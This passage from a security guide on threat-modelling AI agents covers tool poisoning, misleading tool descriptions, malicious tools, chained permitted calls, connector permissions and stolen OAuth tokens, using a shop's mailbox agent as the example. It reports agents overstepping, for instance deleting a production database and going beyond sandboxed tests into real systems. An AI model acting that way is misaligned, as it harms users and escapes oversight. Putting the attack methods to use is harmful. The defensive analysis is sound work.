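| OWASP's 15 threats | Agent-specific problems such as poisoned memory and overloaded human reviewers | Ordinary software flaws and many retrieval weaknesses, which OWASP covers in other guides |
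| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | The most serious kinds of risk, with a shared name for each | Where in a particular system the risk lies |
| MAESTRO | Layers the team forgot, such as monitoring or infrastructure | Routes that cross layers, unless someone draws them |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers or researchers have already used | Accidents and new kinds of attack |
| GovTech Singapore's framework | Risks that come with a capability, such as running code | The route by which an outsider reaches that capability |
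| System-theoretic analysis | Accidents, bad timing, missing feedback | How an attacker would bring about the unsafe action, unless the team asks |

STRIDE is criticised partly for the kind of system it assumes. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a study of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, argues that STRIDE models systems that behave deterministically and does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, makes a similar criticism of both STRIDE and OWASP's list for language models. Yet *MCPThreatHive* still uses STRIDE to sort threats, and reports that each of the 38 threats in an MCP catalogue fits one of its six categories. These points are compatible because a category can fit a threat that has already been found without being much help in finding it.

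Threat labels also overlap. The *MCP-38* catalogue (2026) gives the example of a tool that changes its behaviour after approval, which falls into several of OWASP's agentic categories rather than one. Two teams could record the same threat under different headings and conclude that they had found different threats. An organisation comparing assessments should therefore compare each threat's source, path, action and consequence, and use the category only to look threats up.

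*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 frameworks on how well they cover 193 agentic threats. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, compared with 52.8% for MITRE ATLAS. Those figures include indirect advice. OWASP gave direct, specific mitigations for only 14.5% of the threats (about 28), and ATLAS for 9.8% (about 19). The scores rate the documents' contents, so they don't show how many threats a team would find using either one.

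*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) tested three methods more directly by applying them to a single generative AI system. Two methods found prompt injection in all four of the system's processes, and the third found it in none. All three missed leakage of the system's instructions and offered limited support for threats linked to agentic behaviour. The method with the broadest coverage had a software tool and its own notation for AI components.

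No published study seems to have measured how far analysts agree when they model the same AI agent. The nearest evidence comes from studies of ordinary software, which mostly compare methods. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) summarises several experiments. Teams that applied STRIDE to interactions did better than those that applied it to parts, and attack trees uncovered more threats than an alternative method, but neither difference was statistically significant.

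The evidence does not show that any one method is best, and consistency probably matters more than the choice. A small organisation could apply STRIDE to the interactions, use OWASP's 15 threats to cover what is specific to agents, and ask a few system-theoretic questions about accidents. It should keep that combination from one review to the next. If two people can model the same agent separately, the organisation will learn more about its own process from the differences between their lists than from any of these studies.

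### When every part passes and the sequence does harm

Suppose the shop reviews its agent one part at a time. The mailbox connector requires a login. The order lookup uses an approved account and keeps a log. The memory is encrypted, and the send function works only from the shop's own address. Every part passes, but a stranger's email can still lead the agent to look up someone else's order and send out the details, because the agent has permission for each step.

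Schneider makes this criticism of component-by-component STRIDE, using a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft Copilot in 2025, which let an emailed instruction extract data without a click. Chu (2026) makes the criticism more general in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, drawing on 116 papers to argue that harm can arise from a combination of authorised actions. Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. This means that a strong filter on incoming mail is no evidence that the agent's memory is safe. The theorem covers only attacks confined to one layer, and an attack that passes through several may give each layer's control a chance to catch it.

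Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and argue that sorting threats along one dimension, such as the component affected, can hide the path of an attack. They label each threat by the surface it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the type of agent on which researchers have tested it. They acknowledge that even these four labels leave out the order of events, so an assessor who has classified the threats still has to map the path of each attack.

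STRIDE's defenders can fairly reply that an analyst who applies it to the whole attack path will see the problem, and Schneider largely accepts this. Analysts miss the problem when they stop at the edge of each component. Schneider therefore presents scenario-based modelling as an addition to STRIDE, which remains useful for finding ordinary flaws in individual components.

In scenario-based modelling, the team picks an entry point and describes a concrete sequence of events, asking at each step what could go wrong, which control would prevent it and what follows if that control fails. Schneider then turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees. A tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the necessary steps below, joined by "and" where the attacker needs all of them and by "or" where any one will do. In the shop's threat model, leaking an address takes four steps joined by "and":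 hostile text reaches the model, the model follows it, the order system returns another customer's record, and the reply goes out unchecked. The first step has three branches joined by "or", because the text could arrive by email, in a delivery note or in a saved note. Restricting the order lookup would stop the leak whichever route the text took, while filtering emails would block only one route.

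Trees can also be used to estimate how many attacks get past several controls, but the result depends on whether the controls fail independently. In Schneider's example, a classifier blocks about 85% of injections and a second guardrail blocks about 70%. If the two fail independently, 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of attacks get past both, but if the guardrail misses everything the classifier misses, 15% do. The same cleverly worded text may well fool both controls, so 4.5% is optimistic.

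A team can also work backwards from the harm. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) begins with the assets and the impact of losing them, then uses attack trees to judge how likely each impact is in the particular system. The paper demonstrates this on one personal agent built with OpenClaw. Starting from the harm keeps the number of trees down and suits an impact assessment, which will already list harms to people. Starting from the entry point is more likely to turn up harms that nobody had listed, so a team with enough time should do both.

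The main drawback is the time this takes. The shop's agent has about four sources of outside text and three sensitive actions, so there are 12 pairs to consider. At half an hour each, that is six hours. An office assistant with 15 sources and 20 actions has 300 pairs, which would take 150 hours, more than most organisations will spend. These figures are illustrative, but the number of pairs grows with both lists, so the team has to limit the work. It can merge sources that the same people write to, merge actions that use the same permission, and begin with the worst consequences.

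Assessments based on stories are also harder to repeat. The stories depend on who takes part, so two teams may tell different ones, which fits poorly with the requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 for comparable results. The grid of sources and actions helps if the team records every pair, including the ones it dismissed and why. A later reviewer can then see whether the earlier team considered a route or never thought of it. Schneider ends with a check against MAESTRO's seven layers for a similar reason.

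### Services whose architecture the vendor does not disclose

A company that buys an agent as a service may receive a product description but no diagram. It can still map the accounts it has connected and the permissions it has granted, because it approved them in its own systems. The assessor can draw the vendor's service as one box, assume level 3, and assume that any input text can influence any action the agent takes. This gives a short, pessimistic list of threats, and the assessor can then remove some of them based on the vendor's answers.

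Good questions are ones that a vendor can answer with a setting, a log or a document:

- Which models and which other companies receive our data?
- Does the model choose its own next step, and can it loop?
- Which tools can it call, including ones we have not switched on?
- What does it store between sessions, and can any of that reach another customer?
- Which limits does code enforce, and which are instructions to the model?
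- Who can change the model or the tool descriptions, and how will we find out?

Certification can supply part of the evidence. Schneider describes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents under which an accredited auditor issues a one-year certificate and new tests are run every quarter. The evidence includes the configuration showing which internal services and tool servers the agent may reach, which an assessor needs for the map. The buyer should ask for that configuration and for the signed statement of which controls the audit covered, since some are optional. OWASP has published a table linking its Top 10 to the standard's requirements, but warns that the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

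The contract should cover what the questions can't settle. Besides notice of changes, the buyer needs access to logs of tool calls, quick reports of security incidents, deletion of stored memory when the contract ends, permission to test, and a way to stop the agent at once. Schneider notes that AIUC-1 has no requirement for a kill switch for a compromised agent, so a certificate doesn't guarantee one. If the vendor refuses any of these terms, the buyer may be able to arrange the same protection without the vendor's help. The shop could send all the agent's mail through its own server, where it can keep the log and cut the connection.

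Testing the agent from outside can reveal some of what the missing diagram would have shown. With the vendor's permission and invented customers, the shop can put a harmless, distinctive phrase into each input and look for it in replies, in later sessions and in another test customer's account. This is a form of taint tracing that doesn't require access to the agent's internals. Finding the phrase in the wrong account reveals a real path, but not finding it tells the shop much less, because an agent may behave differently each time. Even 60 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%, since a fault that occurs 5% of the time has about a 4.6% chance of not appearing in 60 independent trials. A determined attacker will also try things the testers did not.

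Each remaining unknown gets its own entry in the risk register. The entry should state the missing fact, the assessor's assumption, the worst consequence if that assumption is right, who accepted it and when the acceptance expires. For example, an entry might read, "The vendor will not say whether stored notes are shared between customers. We assume they are. Memory stays off. The head of customer service has accepted this until 31 March."

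The person who signs off on a risk should have authority over its consequences, which usually rules out the team that wants the product. A manager can reasonably accept a possible loss of money on the shop's behalf. It is much harder to justify accepting, on behalf of customers who don't know about the risk, that a stranger might learn where they live. In that case the shop should limit what the service can access until the outcome is tolerable even under the worst assumption, or not buy the service.

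## Threats from the tools an agent can use

Most of the sensitive actions on a workflow map are tool calls. Something can go wrong at each step of a call:

1. Software puts the name, description and arguments of every available tool into the prompt. Arguments are the values a tool needs, such as an order number. Whoever wrote the description can use it to mislead the model.
2. The model selects a tool and fills in the arguments. It can pick the wrong tool, or the right tool with a harmful value.
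3. Ordinary software runs the tool's code, which may do things that the description leaves out.
4. The tool's output goes back into the prompt, and the model reads it before choosing its next step. The output can be false or contain an attacker's instructions.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. Most hostile text reaches an agent through retrieval tools, while the agent does most damage by using execution tools. An assessor needs to examine both, because a search tool that looks harmless can return text that leads the agent to misuse a payment tool.

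### Descriptions that mislead the model

A supplier can influence an agent's choice of tool by advertising in the tool's description. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a task and a choice of two tools. Adding four kinds of praise, such as "world-class", to one tool's description raised the share of times the models chose it by about 43 percentage points.

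Some of those picks were mistakes. When one tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, nano chose that tool in 16% of trials when it had no praise and 51% when it did. The heater shop's agent might likewise book a "world-class" courier with a 5 kg limit for a 12 kg heater. Neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had.

Putting each tool's limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's rate of correct picks from 49% to 88%. This supports the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to write tool descriptions in one consistent format without persuasive language. Larger models may be less influenced by such language, but *ToolTweak* (2025) reports that an automated attack raised a tool's selection rate from about 20% to as high as 81% by repeatedly rewriting its name and description.

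### Descriptions that contain an attack

In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains malicious instructions for the model. The poisoned tool never has to run, because the model reads its description along with all the others. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 45 real servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. In one design, the poisoned description instructed the model to change the recipient whenever it sent an email, so the harm occurred through the legitimate email tool. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time with OpenAI's o1-mini. An investigator who checked only the tools the agent had called would miss the poisoned one.

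Those models are now old. In July 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in 12 software set-ups with 45 attack scenarios. The researchers connected each agent to an honest tool server and a hostile one, planted a secret file and gave the agent a harmless task. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid tests, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In 255 of the 2,113 successes, the secret demonstrably reached the researchers' test server. Many of the other successes were calls to dummy tools that recorded the request but sent nothing on.

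The choice of model mattered much more than the framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, and none of the 12 deliberately checked descriptions for hidden instructions. Newer models were not always safer, as Mistral Large 3 failed 43.7% of tests and the older Mistral Large 2 failed 21.6%. A better model can't fix every weakness. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two generations of models on tools that web pages offer to agents. Attacks through wording generally worked less well on the newer models, but attacks on the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

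None of these rates can go straight into a risk register as a likelihood. They assume that the hostile tool is already installed, which may be unlikely if the shop uses three tools from known suppliers. But once it is installed, its poisoned description is in the prompt for every email. If the 0.4% rate held for each one, 1,000 emails would produce about four successful attacks. A real attacker can also keep rewording the description, while the researchers used a fixed set of descriptions.

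The organisation that deploys the agent will probably have to check the tool descriptions itself. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, which rejected them all. A scanner that looked for suspicious patterns caught only 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. The organisation can also usefully save the description it approved and have software block the tool if the text changes, but none of the frameworks offered this comparison.

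### Harmful arguments to a legitimate tool

A well-made tool can still do harm if the model gives it the wrong value. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a recent incident in which a gym's booking system accepted a request to cancel another customer's reservation because it did not check whose reservation it was.

Data supplied by an attacker can cause harm without looking like an instruction. Kim and colleagues treat such data, which includes false financial details, as a separate threat from prompt injection. If a fraudster writes to the shop as a customer and gives a new bank account for a refund, the email contains nothing that a prompt injection filter would recognise, and the agent could pay the fraudster while working as designed.

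Attacks on arguments were also the most successful type in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, working in 51.9% of 208 cases. Some harmful argument values exploit the tool itself, because its code inserts the model's text into a command or database query. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws of this general kind in 11 frameworks. Each flaw could let an attacker run their own code.

A tool should check every value the agent passes to it before acting. For a refund, ordinary code can check that the order belongs to the person requesting it, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the money goes back to the original card.

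### Malicious tool code

A tool can have an accurate description and still contain malicious code. If it runs on the same computer as the agent, it usually can't read the conversation, but it can open the same files as the agent. For example, a unit converter could read the agent's stored passwords.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how easily an attacker could produce such tools. Coding models were asked to write tools with 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing passwords, deleting files and adding false records to an agent's memory. A program ran each attempt in a closed test environment, and the model tried again if the harm did not occur. With these retries, every model produced working tools for all 13 behaviours. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro did so with their normal safety training, at an average cost of two to three cents per tool.

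The researchers then hid the malicious code inside 5,727 real tools. They ran a sample of 130, and every one did its advertised job while also causing the hidden harm, so a customer who tried one before buying would have noticed nothing wrong.

Scanners gave limited protection. VirusTotal, a widely used malware service, missed at least 98% of the altered tools for every behaviour. Combining six scanners cut the misses to about 8% but also flagged about two-thirds of 1,147 harmless code collections. Cisco's scanner raised almost no false alarms and caught at least 80% of the altered tools that copied data to an outside server, but it missed every one that put false records in memory. A clean scan is therefore some evidence that a tool does not steal data, but very little evidence that it is safe in other ways.

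Because scanning is this weak, a tool's source matters a great deal. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. It recommends an allow list that names approved versions as well as approved tools, since a safe tool can become malicious in its next update.

### False or hostile output, including from other agents

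A tool can return bad output even if its code isn't malicious. If the order system times out and returns an empty result, the agent may tell a customer that their order does not exist. If an attacker takes over the company that tracks the shop's parcels, the company's replies can put the attacker's instructions into the agent's prompt. A failed lookup should return a clear error, and the agent should treat text from any tool as untrusted, as it would an email from an outsider.

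A call to another agent is also a tool call. Suppose the shop's agent asks a manufacturer's agent whether a heater is under warranty. The answer could be mistaken, made up, or manipulated by a prompt injection in something the other agent has read. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks through another agent succeeded in 13.3% of 120 cases. That was below the average for all attacks, but the shop doesn't control the other agent's model or tools, so it may not know when the risk changes.

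The Australian Signals Directorate describes how a mistake can spread without an attacker. One agent invents a result after a partial failure, and the next accepts it as true. The shop can reduce this danger by asking the manufacturer's agent for specific values, such as a yes or no and an expiry date, instead of free text, which is much harder to check. Ordinary code can then compare the expiry date with the purchase date.

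### Chains of permitted calls

Suppose the shop lets its agent change a delivery address and send a replacement for a lost parcel. Each step is permitted, as in the leak of a customer's address, but together the two tools let a fraudster have a free heater sent to any address.

*STAC* (2025) presents an automated system that builds such chains so that every call except the last is harmless. It runs each call to check that it works, then writes ordinary-looking requests that lead up to the final step. *AgentLAB* (2026) uses similar chains to get agents to do tasks they would refuse if asked directly. In both, the attacker is a user who talks to the agent over several turns. The shop is exposed to this because a fraudster can send several emails, spaced a week apart.

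*AGATE* (2026) argues that a defence has to record where information came from and who authorised each step. The software that carries out the agent's calls is a natural place to keep this record because every request from the model passes through it. However, it may not be able to monitor what a remote service does afterwards.

Assessors can look for chains by considering each pair of write tools and asking what someone could gain by using both. The solution is often a rule about the sequence. For example, the shop could refuse to send a replacement within two weeks of an address change unless a staff member has spoken to the customer.

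### Harm without an attacker

Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, was asked to tidy a folder containing junk, project notes and the only copy of some passwords, and it deleted everything in the folder.

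Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in the three products that normally continue without asking, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks first. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, so the software around the model can greatly affect overstepping, even though it made little difference to most tool poisoning. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged contained no violation.

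Telling an agent exactly what it may do helps, but not reliably. In a small set of tests with Claude Code, explicitly stating the permitted scope cut overstepping from 16–21% to 0–4%, depending on the model. A larger and more varied set of tests on one of those models showed a difference of only 2.6 percentage points.

Instructions can also fail because an agent reads too much into them. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that apparently took the word "continue" as permission to install software. A researcher stopped it after 12 minutes, but a later check found 107 unauthorised folders and a damaged registry of the agent's skills.

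In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume when it should have stopped to ask.

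Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that an AI agent deleted the company's production database with one call, in nine seconds. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the agent used an access token it had found, and that the company had not realised what the token allowed. PocketOS eventually got the data back, but the crisis lasted 30 hours and disrupted rental companies that had no say in the use of the agent. The Verge also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. That account is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, although the deletion itself is well established.

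Developers have begun to search their own records for agents that exceed their permitted access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. The scan confirmed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and found no others as serious. In all four, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

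Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do this, so the rate could be far higher than four in 481 million where there was an opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newer model is less likely to leave its test environment. These were security tests, so neither result gives a rate for a mailbox agent, but they show why an assessor should check what a tool can actually reach.

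*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that organisations grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, while an agent's assignments can change every hour. An agent's permissions therefore usually allow it to do more than anyone has asked it to do.

### The tool record

The assessor can collect these facts in a short record for each tool. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses four categories of consequence that suit its first field: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Suppose the shop wants to let its mailbox agent issue refunds. The record might look like this:

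| Field | Order lookup | Send email | Issue refund (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or writes | Reads private information | Writes: sends information | Writes: spends money |
| Reversible | Not once the details have left the shop | No | Only if the recipient or bank cooperates |
| Highest value per call | One customer's full record | One message to any address | €5,000 |
| Who sees the result | The model | Whoever the model names as the recipient | The customer, then the bookkeeper at the end of the month |
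| Source and version | Maker of the order system, version 4.2 | Public registry, always the latest version | Payment company, version 2.1 |
| Approval needed | None | None | None |

The refund column shows a problem that the description "issues refunds to customers" leaves out. If the shop's most expensive heater costs €600, a genuine refund for one heater should never come near the €5,000 limit, which is the payment company's default. Nobody approves the refunds, and nobody at the shop checks them until the end of the month. One wrong call could cost the shop €5,000, and 20 could cost €100,000 before anyone noticed. The shop should cap each refund at the amount paid for the order and limit the daily total before it considers which refunds need approval.

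The email column shows two more risks. "Always the latest version" means the publisher can change the tool's code or description after the shop has approved it. "Any address" is more serious when the agent also has the order lookup, because it can use the two tools together to send a customer's record to a stranger.

The assessor should fill in the fields from the live settings and from test calls with invented data, not from the supplier's description. As in triage, an unknown value counts as the riskier answer. The assessor should write "unknown" rather than leave the field blank, because a blank is easily mistaken for "no risk".

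Some tools are too general for this record to work well. If a tool can run any command or send any web request, its highest value per call is whatever the agent's computer and accounts can reach. A list of the tools PocketOS meant the agent to use might not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. It is often safest to replace the general tool with a few narrow ones, such as "restart the test server", whose worst outcomes the assessor can write down.

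## Threats from connectors and the permissions they carry

A connector determines whose data an agent's tools can reach, so an assessor needs to know which permissions someone approved when setting it up and whether those permissions still fit the agent's work.

### How a connector gets its access

Most connectors to online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant through these steps as it fetches a file over MCP, which builds on OAuth. For the shop's mailbox, they would look roughly like this:

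1. The agent's software sends the shop's owner to the mail provider's login page. The page lists the access that the software wants, and the owner consents.
2. The provider issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to every later request. Anyone who gets hold of the token can usually use it.
3. The token has a scope, meaning the kinds of access the owner approved, such as "read mail" and "send mail". The provider should refuse any other request.
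4. The token expires, perhaps after an hour. Many providers also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for a new access token without asking the owner again.
5. The owner or an administrator can revoke the access, usually on the provider's settings page.

The current MCP rules are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (28 July 2026). Authorisation is optional. Software that supports it should request only the scopes it needs, but if the server doesn't name the scopes for a request, the software should ask for every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be short, but the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. When a server does this, even software that follows the rules can end up asking for every scope.

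Access also tends to grow. If an agent attempts something its current scopes don't allow, the software can request more, and the specification calls for adding the new scopes to the old ones. *MCP-38* notes that permissions build up as servers gain features, and that nobody reduces them when a feature is removed.

The owner consents only once, but Dissanayaka points out that the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the owner never pictured. A one-hour expiry doesn't solve this if the software can renew the token indefinitely. Some services also accept an existing token until it expires, even after someone has cancelled the access, so the shop should test how long its own connectors keep working after it cancels theirs.

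### The user's rights or the application's rights

A scope such as "read files" limits what the agent can do, but usually not whose files it can read. With delegated access, the agent can reach only what the person asking can reach. With application-wide access, the agent uses one account for everybody, so it acts with all of that account's permissions no matter who asks.

Suppose the shop also gives its staff an office agent, and a warehouse worker asks, "Why is Marta away this week?"

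| | Delegated access | Application-wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rota: "Marta away until Friday" | Agent can read it | Agent can read it |
| Personnel file: "sick leave after surgery" | Agent cannot read it | Agent can read it |
| Likely answer | "Marta is away until Friday." | "Marta is on sick leave after surgery." |

Nobody has attacked the agent here, and the second answer is accurate. It might even score higher on a test of answer quality. The Australian Signals Directorate gives similar examples of overly broad access, including a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's.

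Delegated access is usually safer, but it depends on the user's own permissions being right. If somebody shared the personnel folder with all staff by mistake, the agent can retrieve files that a worker might never have found. A search index with outdated permissions can cause the same problem. Delegated access can also expose more to an attacker when the user is senior. If the owner asks the agent to summarise an email that contains a prompt injection, the attacker's instructions run with the owner's access to contracts, accounts and personnel files. The attacker could do far less damage through an application account that can read only the rota. The best design lets the agent open a record only if the user may see it and the task needs it.

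The mailbox agent has to use the shop's account because the customers who write to it have no login to the order system. That account can open every order, so code has to limit the agent to the customer's own orders.

### The confused deputy

An agent with broad access of its own can easily become a confused deputy. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrates this with a hypothetical procurement agent that handles purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually begin to rely on the procurement agent's outputs.

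An attacker who takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can send carefully worded requests through it that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. An ordinary user could not take these actions.

The finance system in such a case may well check whether the procurement agent is allowed to approve payments, and the agent passes that check. But the system receives only the agent's identity, so it can't check whether the person or tool behind the request has the same permission.

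In a simpler example from the same guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to, and nothing checks the permissions of the insider, who is not in the IT group and has no right to delete logs.

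Attackers can also exploit the consent step. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers pass requests on to an outside service, using one identity there for all their customers. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may skip the consent screen for later requests, even those started by an attacker's program. MCP's guidance therefore requires these servers to obtain consent separately for each program. It also forbids a server from forwarding the token it received to another service, because that service might wrongly trust the token.

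### Why misuse can go unnoticed

A permission check at deployment covers only the connector as it was that day. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of GitHub, a code-hosting service whose official MCP server offered more than 90 tools. Almost all the programs that connect agents to MCP servers enabled new tools automatically. If a server added a tool for deleting an entire repository, the agent could use it without anyone having approved the tool, and the assessment on file would still describe the older, safer set.

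Broad permissions also remove a useful warning. If the procurement agent could only read contracts, an attacker's first attempt to change one would leave a refusal in the log. With broad access, the attempt succeeds and the log contains no refusal.

Logs may not show where a request came from. If the finance system records "14:02, procurement agent, approved payment of €18,400," the entry looks the same whether the request came from a manager, another agent or an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate describes this problem in its procurement scenario, where logs that appear legitimate delay detection. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, traces part of the problem to OAuth. If one agent passes a task to a second, which then calls a tool, the OAuth token identifies the last caller but doesn't record who delegated the task.

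If a log records only the user's name, an employee can appear to have done something that the agent did. Each entry should identify the agent, the person who made the original request, the task, and any other agents that passed the task on. Without these details, investigators have to match times across several logs, which may be impossible if the agent handles hundreds of tasks an hour.

### Why two connectors can be riskier than each alone

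The shop's order system contains customers' home addresses, and its mailbox contains automatic replies such as "I am on holiday until 20 August." Neither reveals much on its own, but an agent connected to both could list the empty houses and the dates when their owners will return. The agent could do this in response to one question, whereas a person working by hand would need days, and somebody might ask why.

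Reviewing each connector separately would miss this danger because neither source contains the sensitive fact. The assessor should therefore ask what someone could learn about a person by combining the records, as well as what each record reveals.

Prompt injection creates a second kind of combined risk. To steal data this way, an attacker needs a way to get text to the agent, data worth taking, and a way to send it out. A connector to public websites lets the attacker get text to the agent but may expose nothing private. A connector to internal files exposes data worth taking, but outsiders may be unable to write to those files. If one agent has both connectors, an attacker can put instructions on a web page that direct it to the files.

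Even a read-only connector can leak private data, which makes the risk easy to overlook. "Read-only" means that the agent can't change the other system, but the agent can still send information out. When it opens a web page, for example, it sends the page's address to somebody else's server, and that address can contain text from a private file.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a demonstration from the 2026 Black Hat USA security conference. Researchers tested agents that work inside a web browser, where the user is already logged in to many services. With Claude in Chrome, one request to summarise an inbox led to the theft of the user's Gmail messages, the sharing of their Google Drive, and the takeover of their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The demonstration shows how far an attack can spread when one agent can use all of a user's open sessions, but not how often such attacks succeed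 in normal use.

Ten connectors form 45 pairs, so an assessor can save time by first marking the connectors that bring in outsiders' text, those that reach private data and those that can send information out. An agent with all three kinds deserves the closest review. Often the easiest remedy is to split its work between two agents that can't pass free text to each other.

### Stolen tokens

An attacker who steals a connector's token doesn't have to manipulate the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warn that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them.

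The best-known case involves Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep client records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections.

According to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used stolen tokens to read email in a very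 small number of Google Workspace accounts.

CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes Google as knowing of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The two figures measure different things, and many affected companies may never have announced it. The attacker reached customers through one supplier's breach, without needing to break into the customers' own systems.

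The tokens' scope limited some of the damage. In Google Workspace, the attacker could open only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not the customer's other mailboxes. Shorter token lifetimes would also have helped, but only after the attacker lost access to Drift's token store, because until then the attacker could have kept collecting new tokens.

A similar incident occurred in November at Airbyte, which copies data between other systems. Tricot (2026) reports in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that an attacker read, or may have read, stored credentials belonging to about 20% of the company's cloud customers. One of the two weaknesses behind the attack was an MCP server with insufficient security controls. Investigators found no evidence that the attacker took the data customers were copying, but a stolen credential remains usable until the customer revokes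 it. Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrowly scoped ones.

Employees can create the same exposure without telling anyone. IT Brief New Zealand quotes Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, on a breach at the web hosting company Vercel. An employee had signed up for an AI app with a work account and granted it broad Google Workspace permissions. The attacker who stole the resulting token didn't need a password or a second login factor. A list of only the connectors IT installed would have missed this app, so the shop should export the list of apps that have been granted access to its mail and file services.

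The software that handles tokens can have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports a weakness in a widely available kit for building MCP software. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it, so organisations that use the kit should check their version.

### How common weak access controls are

University research is a better source on excessive permissions than the many figures published by security companies, which also sell products to fix the problem. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the public internet and checked how each one controlled access.

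| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one exposed a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses.

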